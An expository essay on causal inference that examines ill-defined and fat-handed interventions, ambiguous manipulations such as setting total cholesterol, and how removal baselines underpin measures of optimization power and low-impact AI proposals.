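# Ill-defined interventions: measuring the influence of a system that cannot be cleanly removed from its world

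## Interventions, removal and measures of optimization

Researchers estimate how much humanity shapes the Earth by comparing the planet as it is with the planet as it would be without people, and treating the difference as humanity's influence. Doctors reason in the same way about a drug, and economists about a tax. The method is attractive because it requires only a second world to compare with the first, not a theory of what influence is.

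"The Earth without humans" could describe several different worlds. Humans might never have evolved, they might have died out before anyone farmed, or they might vanish tonight, leaving behind their cattle, their unattended dams and the carbon dioxide their engines have already emitted. Comparing today's forests with the forests in each of these worlds could give three different answers. Even choosing "never evolved" leaves open which line of primates failed, when it failed, and whether some close relative moved into the same valleys.

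A removal is an intervention meant to produce the world as it would be without a given system. A system is entangled if it is so tied to its surroundings that it cannot be removed without changing them. Humanity is one example, and software used throughout an economy may be another. To see what goes wrong when someone tries to remove an entangled system, it helps to start with cases where changing one thing and leaving the rest alone has an exact meaning.

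### Setting a variable from outside

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach, which represents a system as a list of variables with one equation for each. The equation for a variable X has the form X = F(parents of X, U), where the parents are the direct causes of X that the model includes and U stands for everything the model leaves out. In these structural equations, the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equations cannot be rearranged as in ordinary algebra. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps to produce gives a causal graph.

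Air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings on storms, so a causal graph has an arrow from pressure to each of them and none between the needle and the storm. A falling needle is therefore a sign of bad weather, but pushing the needle down with a finger has no effect on the weather. The push is an intervention, a change imposed on a variable from outside that overrides whatever normally sets it. To represent it, the modeller replaces the equation for the needle with the chosen value, leaves every other equation alone and solves the system again. In the graph, this removes the arrows into the needle.

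Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x). Let X be the needle's position and Y the storm. Watching the needle gives P(Y | X = x), which differs from P(Y), while pushing it gives P(Y | do(X = x)), which equals P(Y).

All this assumes modularity, meaning that one equation can change while the others stay as they were. For a barometer, it must be possible to stop the air from moving the needle without changing how the air produces storms. That assumption is uncontroversial, but modularity in an economy or a biosphere is a substantial claim that may be false.

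Records of an undisturbed system cannot replace such a model. Suppose that Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. The first equation and this new one fit exactly the same measurements of X, Y and Z as the original pair. But raising Y by one unit from outside increases Z by three units under the original equations and leaves it unchanged under the rewritten ones. Similarly, even a perfect record of the Earth with humans on it would not show what the Earth would be like without them, so someone has to supply the equations.

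Removing a system also requires more than setting a variable. The needle is one variable with one value, whereas humanity has no single equation of its own in a model of the Earth. Human choices appear on the right-hand side of the equations for river flow, soil, fisheries and climate. Deleting them leaves gaps, and the modeller must decide how to fill each one. For example, the structural equations for the inhabited Earth do not specify how a river flows below a dam that has no operator.

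### Woodward's ideal intervention

A clumsy manipulation can give a misleading result even when there is a single variable to set. The philosopher James Woodward therefore set out conditions for an ideal intervention, one that sets a single variable and affects everything else only through that variable. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* lists three of these conditions for an intervention on X meant to reveal the effect of X on Y.

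The intervention must take over X completely, so that the old causes of X no longer affect its value. It must affect Y only through X. A drug trial breaks this condition when patients recover because somebody treated them, even though the pill has no chemical effect. The intervention must also be independent of the other causes of Y. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer needle will find that the needle's position still correlates with storms, and may conclude that the needle causes them. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the intervention must leave all causes of Y that are not on the path through X at their existing values.

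The effect of X on Y is then the difference between the values Y takes under two such settings of X, in stated background circumstances. Because the conditions mention Y throughout, an intervention can be well defined for one outcome and ill defined for another, as Dong stresses. Removing humanity from the Earth in any of the ways above leaves the Moon's orbit practically unchanged, so the effect on the orbit is determinate, meaning that it is the same however the manipulation is carried out. The effect on forest cover may depend on how humanity is removed.

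None of this requires anyone to be able to perform the intervention. No one can double the distance to the Moon, and every physically possible way of doing it might also disturb something else. Woodward argued that the effect on the tides is still well-defined, because it follows from Newtonian mechanics. The tide-raising force falls with the cube of the distance, so it would drop to an eighth. We can therefore ask what an empty Earth would be like even though we can't empty it. But we have nothing comparable to Newton's laws to determine how the soils, herds and rivers would carry on.

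The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a reading on which "if X were set to this, Y would be that" is true only if every intervention fitting the description of X gives the stated result for Y. Suppose Y equals 3 only when X is 1.5. Then "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is false, even if X is actually 1.5, because other values in that range give a different Y. "Without humans" is more like the range than the single value, because it covers many possible interventions.

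### Optimization power in bits

A flood and a farmer can both change a valley, but only the farmer changes it toward an outcome he prefers. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes a way to measure this directed influence. The possible outcomes are ranked by the system's preferences, and the system's score is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possibilities at least as good as the outcome that occurred. If a system achieves the second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes, that share is two-eighths and the score is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. The logarithm keeps the scores manageable, since the improbabilities soon become enormous. Yudkowsky's example is the number of times one would have to shuffle the letters of a book at random to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

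Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, and in most real situations they are nothing of the kind. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore weights them by a default distribution, the probabilities of outcomes in the comparison world without the optimizer. Writing P₀ for that distribution and x for the outcome that occurred, the definition becomes:

optimization power of x = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x)

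Yudkowsky had already described the quantity as the improbability of the event "in the absence of optimization", so the change makes explicit what his description implied.

A robot is sent to tidy a room, which can end up either tidy or untidy. The robot's builder puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1/2048. If the robot succeeds, it scores 11 bits, because 2048 is 2 to the power of 11. If it fails, it scores zero, because both states are at least as good as untidy, so the default probability of doing at least that well is 1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging over its possible outcomes, so a robot that succeeds nine times in ten scores 9.9 bits.

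The score of 11 depends on both the robot and how the room would have turned out without it. If the room had an even chance of being tidy anyway, the same robot, doing the same work with the same result, would score 1 bit. If the chance had been one in 1,048,576, it would score 20, and if the builder set the chance at zero, the score would be infinite. Some critics hold this dependence against the measure, but nobody can compute a score without specifying P₀ in some way.

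The robot's builder can fill it in by preparing many rooms with the same mess, putting a robot in half of them, and counting the outcomes. Estimating a chance as small as 1 in 2048 would take many thousands of rooms, but the experiment would be clearly defined, because keeping a robot out of a room changes nothing else about the room.

### Removal as the source of the default

Most work that needs a comparison world gets one by removing the system or making it idle. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* interprets the default distribution as a person's beliefs about what happens if they do not act, or if they take some default action. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, scores a system by how far it raises the probability of rare but valid futures above their probability under "passive dynamics". If δ is the passive probability of such a set of futures and p is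 their probability with the system acting, the score is (p − δ)/δ. For the tidying robot, the score is 2047, and adding one and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 11 again. In this case, the two scores are the same comparison on different scales, and Chattopadhyay likewise has to fix the passive baseline before calculating a score.

Research on AI systems that avoid side effects has had to be more specific about the comparison world, because a machine is meant to compute it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which the AI never successfully starts. To make that world definite, they have the start signal travel along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then compare the futures that follow if the signal arrives with those that follow if it does not. The AI pursues its goal minus a penalty for the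 difference between the two.

The gap between the two futures is never exactly zero, since a single blocked signal leaves particles in different places throughout the future. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare the futures only on a very long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They leave out any variable too directly connected with the switch, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. They also propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running, and any visible difference would then come from its decisions, not from its mere existence.

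That precaution matters because absence and inaction are different baselines: a robot switched off in the middle of the floor is still an obstacle. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes three comparison worlds: the world as it was when the agent started, the world in which the agent has never acted, and the world in which it does not act from now on. For humanity, these would be roughly the Earth when the first humans arrived, today's Earth if humans had never done anything, and the Earth if everyone stopped acting now. The second is hard to picture because a population that did nothing at all would soon starve.

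*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) collects further examples, which use the baseline for different purposes. Studies of over-optimization compare performance with what happens under no optimization, while the side-effects literature penalizes any departure from the baseline, good or bad. One proposal it describes, by Vanessa Kosoy, defines a baseline without removing anything. The agent may hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is the performance of an agent that always does so. This gives a definite comparison, but with a world that has the human's competence in place of the agent's, rather than one that has neither.

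Removal remains the usual choice, but it can fail in three ways. First, the instruction to remove the system may be an ambiguous manipulation, meaning that its description fits several underlying changes with different effects. Dong's example is a trial that lowers total cholesterol without specifying which of its components to lower. Second, removal may be a fat-hand intervention, which changes other causes of the outcome besides its target. Third, the rest of the world may respond to the system's absence and settle into a new state. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that if the signal failed to get through, people would probably just try to turn the AI on again.

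## Ambiguous manipulations: one instruction, several ways to carry it out

Dong's cholesterol trial comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), by the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, who gave the example exact probabilities. Total cholesterol is a macro variable, meaning it is computed from more detailed variables, here HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. In the example, each is either low or high. One person in five has high HDL and two in five have high LDL, and the two levels are statistically independent. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one component is high.

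| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium. If she does it by making HDL high and LDL low, the chance of heart disease is 0.1. If she makes LDL high and HDL low, it is 0.8. The rate in the untreated population is 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.484. The same instruction could therefore reduce cases by about 79% or increase them by about 65%, depending on how she carries it out.

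The records of untreated people suggest yet another figure. People with medium cholesterol make up 0.44 of the population, and their rate of heart disease is (0.012 + 0.256)/0.44, or about 0.61. This is an average over people who each have a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8, and it is closer to 0.8 because eight in eleven of them have high LDL.

### Why a randomized trial would not reveal the problem

Suppose a company tests a drug that brings total cholesterol to medium by raising HDL and lowering LDL. With enough patients, the estimated risk in the treated group would be very close to 0.1. If a competitor's drug reached the same total by lowering HDL and raising LDL, the estimate would be 0.8, with an equally small margin of error. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated patients alike before treatment begins, but it does not compare different ways of reaching the same total. As Spirtes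 and Scheines point out, nothing in either trial would indicate that the result depended on the method.

Ordinary records can contain a clue that the trial lacks. Spirtes and Scheines include another condition, Disease 1, which has a probability of 0.9 in people with high HDL and 0.2 in those with low HDL. Their figures imply that, among people with medium cholesterol, about 36% of those with Disease 1 also have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. If heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, the two percentages would be equal. In the trial they would be equal anyway, because every treated patient has the same HDL and LDL. But an unmeasured cause of both diseases could also produce the difference seen in the records, so the clue is not conclusive.

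Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers to the question of what setting total cholesterol to medium does to heart disease. One is to give both possible results, 0.1 and 0.8. Another is to assign probabilities to the underlying changes and average the results. If the changes are equally likely, the average is 0.45, which looks like a slight improvement on 0.484, although neither change produces a slight improvement. A third is "can't tell". The fourth is to give a single figure, such as 0.1, without mentioning the other. A trial would give this fourth answer, which they call misleading.

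### Determinate for one outcome and not for another

Their second example changes only the probabilities of heart disease, which are now 0.1 at low total cholesterol, 0.3 at medium (whichever component is high), and 0.8 at high. Setting the total to medium gives 0.3 whether the doctor raises HDL or LDL, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The effect on Disease 1 is still indeterminate, because its probability is 0.9 if she raises HDL and 0.2 if she raises LDL.

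A determinate effect of this kind requires two probabilities to match exactly. Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume that such matches do not happen by accident, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow for this match. It would be rash to assume a match without a reason to expect one, such as a mechanism that responds only to the total.

Leaving the components out of the model does not remove the ambiguity either. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* points out that whether an action counts as manipulating a variable depends on which other variables the model includes. In a model that contains just total cholesterol and heart disease, a diet manipulates only total cholesterol. Once the modeller adds HDL and LDL, the same diet manipulates both. The smaller model looks unambiguous, but patients on different diets will still have different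 risks.

### The dispute over obesity

In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of body weight on mortality is undefined until someone specifies how the weight is changed. Two methods could bring the same person to the same body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, but lead to different lifespans. Hernán's textbook with James Robins, *Causal Inference* (2024), gives the example of a man called Zeus, whose survival to 50 depends on how he gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50.

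Hernán and Taubman object on technical grounds that studies of obesity violate consistency. Consistency means that a person who already has a given weight has the same outcome she would have had if someone had set her weight to that value. If different ways of setting her weight lead to different outcomes, there is no single outcome to match. They thought research meant to guide policy might do better to study diet and exercise.

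The textbook acknowledges that once researchers specify when and by what procedure weight changes, they are measuring the effect of that procedure and no longer the effect of obesity. They can also never specify the procedure completely, so a treatment counts as sufficiently well-defined when experts agree that no meaningful vagueness remains. For example, nobody specifies whether a jogger should run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because experts agree that it makes no difference, but they could be wrong.

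Dong makes a more serious objection. Zeus may die in the first universe because lack of exercise damages his heart directly. In that case the 20 kilograms could have the same effect in both universes, and the different outcomes would come from a side effect of the method. Researchers who knew the size of the side effect could subtract it. Hernán and Taubman show that different methods of changing weight have different results, but not that the effect of the fat itself differs. Whether it does depends on the physiology of fat tissue, and their argument does not settle it.

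Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that the effect of obesity is a legitimate quantity even if nobody can manipulate obesity directly. In his notation, do(obesity = x) means the smallest hypothetical change that makes obesity equal to x, without reference to any diet or exercise programme. He compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. We can change the pressure only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but we can still talk about its effect on how bumpy the ride is. He argues that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

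Pearl also wants such quantities for a practical reason. Governments can ban cigarette advertising but cannot simply stop people smoking, and a ban may work differently in each country. The effect of smoking on cancer is a more stable biological fact, which researchers can use to predict the results of many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, for example, they would know without further trials that higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer rates.

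Pearl is right that an effect can exist even though every practical way of producing its cause has side effects. But the tyre is a favourable example, because the ride depends on the gas only through its pressure. In the first cholesterol example, heart disease does not depend only on total cholesterol, and no operation can set the total without setting its components. Pearl partly concedes this when he calls body mass index a coarse proxy and says he would describe obesity by a list of factors. He also accepts that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", gives a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. His defence therefore works for a suitably detailed description of a person's fat, but it does not guarantee that body weight alone has a determinate effect.

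*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a test proposed by Yanovski and colleagues, in which researchers would randomly assign people to several programmes that produce weight loss through different mechanisms. If health improved by similar amounts in all of them, that would be good evidence that weight loss itself was responsible, though not conclusive, because the programmes could share a side effect. If the improvements differed, that would leave open Dong's question of whether the cause was the programmes' side effects or differences in the effects of the weight loss.

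VanderWeele (2018) takes an intermediate position in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*. He calls a hypothetical intervention well-defined for an outcome if the specified state, together with the state of the universe and the laws of nature, entails a single value or probability distribution of that outcome for every individual. This does not require a human action, since we can imagine one genetic variant being different and everything else staying the same, even if nobody can alter it. A human action is also not always enough. "Take the pill" is ambiguous if some patients do better taking it in the morning than in the evening.

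His example of an ambiguous state is a town at 30 degrees instead of 40. The wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have to be different, and they could differ in many ways. Pearl replies that one can hold all those factors at their current values and change only the temperature. That specifies a definite world, but a strange one, in which a single town is suddenly ten degrees cooler than its surroundings. Choosing what to hold fixed makes the question precise, but it may also change the question. Someone who wanted to know how many people would have gone to the beach on a cooler day was asking about different weather across the region.

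### Impossible and ill-defined

Part of the dispute arose from confusing infeasible interventions with poorly specified ones. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce understood the approach associated with Hernán to allow only hypothetical interventions that humans can bring about. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt replied in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* that an intervention should ideally be specific but need not be feasible.

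Woodward's question about doubling the Moon's distance has a definite answer even though nobody can move the Moon that far. A doctor could bring a patient's total cholesterol to medium this month, but the effect on heart disease would be ambiguous.

Even the Moon example is well defined only for some outcomes. The new distance determines the tide-raising force at the moment of the change, but the tides a year later also depend on the Moon's speed, which the instruction does not specify. If the Moon slowed to the right speed for a circular orbit at the new distance, the force would stay at an eighth of its present strength. If it kept its present speed, which is about the escape speed at that distance, it would drift away (ignoring the Sun's pull) and the lunar tides would almost disappear.

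Dong therefore sets two conditions for a well-defined intervention. The effect of interest must be sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions, and the researcher must be able to work out that effect, directly or indirectly, from the intervention actually available with the resources at hand. The remedy depends on which condition fails. Total cholesterol fails the first, so researchers should replace it with HDL and LDL. Holding LDL fixed while changing the total would not solve the problem, because that is just a change in HDL. The effect of Zeus's weight might fail only the second, in which case researchers should keep the variable and try to correct for the side effects of exercise.

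"Sufficiently" leaves room for judgement. Dong accepts some ambiguity because coarse variables are easier to measure and apply to more cases. For example, ecologists have found that more diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. The effect of diversity may still be reasonably determinate among habitats where species interact in similar ways. Dong is more doubtful about variables whose definition is disputed, such as race.

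### Averaging over versions of a treatment

Sometimes researchers cannot find out which version of a treatment each person received, or do not need to. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome under version k of treatment a. If any of three surgeons might perform an operation, a patient has three possible outcomes under surgery: Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3). If the three are equal for every patient, it does not matter who operates, and the effect of surgery is well defined. If they differ, one can still define an average effect of surgery in which each patient has the surgeon she would in fact have been given. That average is useful to a patient who cannot choose her surgeon. It is also useful to a health service choosing between surgery and radiation, because the best surgeon cannot operate on everyone.

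By the same reasoning, the figure of 0.61 in the cholesterol example is the rate that would result if people reached medium cholesterol in the proportions that occur naturally, with eight in eleven having high LDL. *Latent variation in pathogen strain-specific effects under multiple-versions-of-treatment theory* (2026) applies the idea to infections, where some strains are more virulent than others. Under suitable assumptions, a comparison of infected and uninfected people that ignores strain estimates the result of a trial in which researchers would assign strains at random, according to their natural frequencies among people with similar characteristics. If a virulent strain became more common, the estimated effect of infection would rise even though no strain had become more dangerous.

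An average of this kind depends on how people come to receive each version, which a written protocol may not specify. *Causal Inference* describes two correctly randomized trials of an operation, with the same protocol and identical populations. In the first, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the second, patients go to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die.

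*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how much hidden versions of a treatment could matter. In its invented data on golfers, 10% of those who use a putter for their second shot finish the hole in two strokes or fewer, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. The golfers who putt may be better players. They may also be luckier, because their first shot has landed on the green. The paper treats the position of the ball as a version of the treatment.

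Under the paper's assumptions about how much the players differ in advance, the gap in success rates after adjusting for those differences is between 0.05 and 0.43. Subtracting K, the bias from hidden versions, gives the true effect. If K were 0.1, the true effect would be between −0.05 and 0.33, and putting might not help at all. Researchers cannot estimate K from the data, so they have to choose it from their knowledge of the subject. A large randomized trial would remove the uncertainty about differences between players, but K could still be nonzero without adequate control and blinding.

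*Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) tries to estimate the effects of treatment versions that nobody recorded. It represents them as hidden components of a statistical model, and the results have their intended meaning only if those components correspond to real versions. Such methods are promising when there are many treated people to compare, but they help little with the removal of humanity, because we have only one Earth to observe.

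### Several ways to be absent

In medical studies, it is usually the treatment that comes in several versions. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a study of liver transplants, allows for differences in the quality of donated livers but treats going without a transplant as a single condition. With removal, researchers can measure the world with the system, but the world without it has several versions. They want to estimate the actual outcome minus the outcome that the same world would have had without the system. Statisticians call this the effect of treatment on the treated, and VanderWeele and Hernan's result for estimating it assumes only one version of the control condition.

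Epidemiologists have met the same difficulty when they try to remove a risk. The population attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to the risk. After estimates of the deaths attributable to obesity disagreed, Levine (2006) argued in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that better statistical models and data alone could not settle how to interpret such figures. Levine argued that researchers also had to discuss which specific interventions would reduce the risk and what else those interventions would do.

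Suppose that a household has owned a tidying robot for five years and dismissed its cleaner after buying it. "The household without the robot" could mean at least three things:

- The household never bought a robot and still employs the cleaner.
- Someone switches the robot off today and puts it in the shed, leaving a room that it tidied this morning and nobody to tidy it tomorrow.
- The household has a robot from a rival manufacturer.

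The room will probably be tidy tonight in all three cases. In a month it will probably be tidy in the first and third, and untidy in the second unless someone has hired a cleaner or started tidying. The robot's effect therefore depends on which kind of absence we choose and when we look at the room.

"Never built" and "switched off today" are sure to give the same result for a given outcome if nothing the system did in the past can still affect that outcome, and nobody has changed their own arrangements, in ways that matter to it, because the system existed. Under those conditions, replacing the system with a rival also gives that result if the rival does not affect the outcome. If the rival does the same work equally well, comparing the world with the system to the world with the rival gives an effect of zero, however much work the system does. The three manipulations could also agree by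 coincidence, but researchers would need a reason to expect that.

The date of removal also matters. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes VanderWeele's proposal to count different starting times as versions of a treatment, and the same applies to the date a system disappears. If humans had vanished in 1700, they would have left farmland but no motorways.

Some outcomes don't depend on how humans are removed. Car engines would emit no carbon dioxide next year if humans had never evolved or if they vanished tonight. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air next year would differ between those two worlds, because much of what engines have already emitted would remain if humans vanished tonight. VanderWeele suggests that a coarser outcome can reduce ambiguity, and it would here, because carbon dioxide would make up less than 1% of the air in both worlds. But carbon dioxide would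 also make up less than 1% of the air if humans stayed, so by that measure humanity would appear to have had no effect.

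## Fat-hand interventions: changing more than the target

Researchers may know which kind of absence they mean but still be unable to produce it without disturbing other things that affect the outcome. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines compares this to a chess player whose fat hand knocks over other pieces when reaching for one, and credits Kevin Kelly with the name "fat hand". A fat-hand intervention changes causes of the outcome other than its target, so it violates Woodward's condition that an intervention on X must affect Y only through X. Dong calls such interventions ham-handed.

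Suppose Y = 2X + 3Z, and X and Z both start at 1, so Y is 5. An experimenter switches X from 1 to 0, and the same action moves Z from 1 to 0.5. Y falls to 1.5, a drop of 3.5. X accounts for 2 and Z for the other 1.5, so an experimenter who credits X with the whole drop overstates its effect by 75%. A side effect can also hide a real effect. If the action had raised Z to 5/3, Y would have stayed at 5 and X would have seemed to do nothing.

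If Z fell because X was switched off, then the change in Z is part of X's effect, and 3.5 is the correct total effect. The intervention is fat-handed only if the action affects Z by a route that does not run through X. The measurements before and after the action are the same in both cases, so the experimenter needs to know something about the causal graph to interpret them.

A fat-hand intervention can be completely specified, and the experimenter may get the same result every time she repeats it. The description of an ambiguous manipulation leaves open which change she should make, even if she could make each one cleanly. Removing a colony of beavers from a stream could have both faults. "Without beavers" might mean trapping the animals and leaving their dam, or demolishing the dam as well, and the water level would differ. If the trappers also trample the banks, the stream will run muddier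 for a reason unrelated to the beavers. Specifying what happens to the dam removes the ambiguity but doesn't prevent the trampling.

### Correcting for a side effect

Whether a fat hand ruins an experiment depends on what the experimenter can measure. Scheines notes that if the action affects Y through a measured variable Z, the experimenter can check whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same value of Z. If the action affects Y directly, with no measured variable in between, he calls the flaw fatal to causal inference. Comparing cases with the same Z also discards any part of X's effect that runs through Z.

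A second intervention, flawed in a different way, can also help. Suppose another way of switching off X lowers Z only to 0.8, and Y then falls by 2.6. If a is the effect of X and b is the effect of Z, the two experiments give a + 0.5b = 3.5 and a + 0.2b = 2.6. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 3, so a = 2. This works only if the effects add up in this way and neither intervention has other unmeasured side effects.

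Side effects distort an estimate more when the intervention barely moves its target. For interventions that only nudge X and leave its usual causes in place, Scheines describes a standard method that divides the resulting change in Y by the change in X. If the nudge changes X by α and each unit of X changes Y by β, then Y changes by αβ, and dividing by α gives β. But if the nudge also changes Y by γ through another route, the method gives β + γ/α. In the example, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so an action that moves X by a full unit gives an estimate of 3.5, while one with the same side effect that moves X by only 0.1 gives 17.

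### Finding out what an intervention changed

A chemical that biologists use to block one protein may act on several others. *Exact Bayesian Structure Learning from Uncertain Interventions* (2007), by the computer scientists Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy, shows how to infer the chemical's targets and the causal network at the same time. Their method adds a variable to the causal graph for each intervention and uses the data to infer which arrows run from it. A protein that changes only because a protein upstream has changed needs no arrow from the chemical. If it changes by more than its upstream causes can explain, that is evidence that the chemical acts on it directly. Eaton and Murphy applied the method to measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells.

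The method depends on measuring the right variables. If a chemical acts through a substance that nobody recorded, the graph will show an arrow straight from the chemical to whatever that substance affects. This problem is worse for psychologists than for cell biologists. The philosopher Markus Eronen argued in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (2020) that psychological interventions are likely to change several variables at once. A course of therapy meant to reduce a patient's worrying might also improve her sleep and give her more hope of recovering. Eronen adds that mental states are difficult to measure, which makes it hard to tell how fat-handed the intervention was. One response he discusses is to focus more on finding reliable patterns without claiming that they are causal.

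Ecologists who remove a species often cannot avoid disturbing the site, so they try to disturb the comparison site in the same way. In 1977, James Brown and his colleagues began removing kangaroo rats from plots in the Arizona desert. They fenced both these plots and the control plots. The control fences had gates large enough for every kind of rodent, while the gates in the removal fences let smaller rodents through but kept kangaroo rats out. Brown and Edward Heske reported in *Science* (1990) that after twelve years, tall grasses had become about three times as dense where kangaroo rats were missing, and rodents typical of grassland had moved in. Some of the effect on the plants may have been indirect, through other species, but the fences alone could not explain the change.

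The earlier example shows why the design works. Let X be the presence of the animals and Z be whatever a fence alters. In the removal plot, X is 0, Z is 0.5 and Y is 1.5. In the fenced control plot, X is 1, Z is 0.5 and Y is 3.5. Because Z is the same in both plots, the difference of 2 in Y is the effect of X alone, and the ecologist doesn't need to measure Z.

The subtraction would be less informative if a fence had a larger effect where kangaroo rats were present than where they were absent. It would then give the animals' effect on fenced land, which might differ from their effect on open desert. Marine ecologists have a further difficulty, because a cage that keeps out predators also shades the seabed and slows the water. They often add a partial cage that predators can enter, but its missing sides let in more water than a full cage would.

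For humanity, the equivalent control would be an Earth that had undergone the disturbance of removal but still had its people. We can imagine every human vanishing tonight and stipulate that nothing else is disturbed. But if we imagine a plague or a war removing them, the comparison also includes the damage it does to other animals and to buildings, and we have no control Earth that would let us subtract that damage.

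### When the target is made of what it affects

A more careful experimenter could in principle have avoided all of these side effects, but no amount of care can prevent side effects when the target consists of the things it is supposed to affect.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver asked how scientists can tell which parts of a system belong to the mechanism behind its behaviour. Blood flow in the brain increases when someone performs a mental task, but Craver argued that preventing the increase would not stop her from performing it, so he excluded it from the mechanism. His test, mutual manipulability, requires that changing what the part does changes what the whole does, and vice versa. He called this relation constitution and distinguished it from causation. A cause is separate from its effect and normally comes first, whereas a part lies inside the whole and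 acts while the whole is acting.

Baumgartner and Gebharter's main example in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of potassium ions suddenly leaving certain cells, the pressure in those cells dropping, and their tissue collapsing. A botanist can work from the bottom up by blocking the potassium channels and watching the leaves, or from the top down by touching the plant and measuring the potassium. The release of potassium seems to pass Craver's test, provided that touching the plant is an ideal intervention on the folding.

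Baumgartner and Gebharter prove that touching the plant is not an ideal intervention on the folding of its leaves. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes, so whatever makes the leaves fold must also change at least one event in the cells. The folding consists of those events, so it does not cause them. The touch must therefore affect the cells by a route that does not go through the folding, which an ideal intervention may not do. The same reasoning applies to any other cause of the folding, and to any whole that cannot change without a change in its parts. Combined with Woodward's original definition of an intervention, Craver's test would imply that nothing is ever a constituent of anything, because one of the two experiments it requires is impossible.

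The proof does not rule out an ideal intervention on a part, because a few cells can change while the leaf moves exactly as before.

Bert Leuridan avoids the conclusion by treating constitution as a form of causation that runs both ways. The potassium release and the folding would then cause each other, instantaneously and in the same region of space. Baumgartner and Gebharter report that most philosophers of mechanisms reject this, and they point out how little such loops resemble ordinary causes. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, keeps Craver's experiments but interprets them as fat-hand interventions. On that view, the touch changes the whole and its parts together, so we need not suppose that either causes the other.

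### Woodward's amended condition

In 2011, Woodward responded to the general difficulty by relaxing his definition of an intervention. As Baumgartner and Gebharter describe it, an intervention on X may now affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as long as the route runs through a variable that X depends on non-causally, such as one of its parts. Testing the effect of X also no longer requires holding those parts fixed while changing X, which was impossible. Under the new definition, touching the mimosa counts as an intervention on the folding.

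Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the amendment replaces one contradiction with another. On Woodward's definition, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while the other relevant variables are held fixed. Under the amendment, the touch counts as an intervention on the folding, and it changes the potassium, so the folding causes the potassium release. Blocking the channels shows that the potassium release also causes the folding. Both conclusions contradict the starting assumption that neither causes the other.

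Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest requiring that an effect come strictly later than its cause. The folding and the potassium release overlap in time, so a simultaneous change in both would no longer count as causation. They do not claim that this definition suits every use of the word "cause", and they acknowledge that it has a drawback. The two experiments no longer provide evidence that the potassium release is part of the folding, since a touch with two separate effects could give the same results.

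The amendment also does not remove ambiguity. Dong accepts a revision like Woodward's for models that include both a variable and the variables it depends on. Such a revision can allow a fat-hand intervention on total cholesterol, but the effect on heart disease still depends on which component of cholesterol changes.

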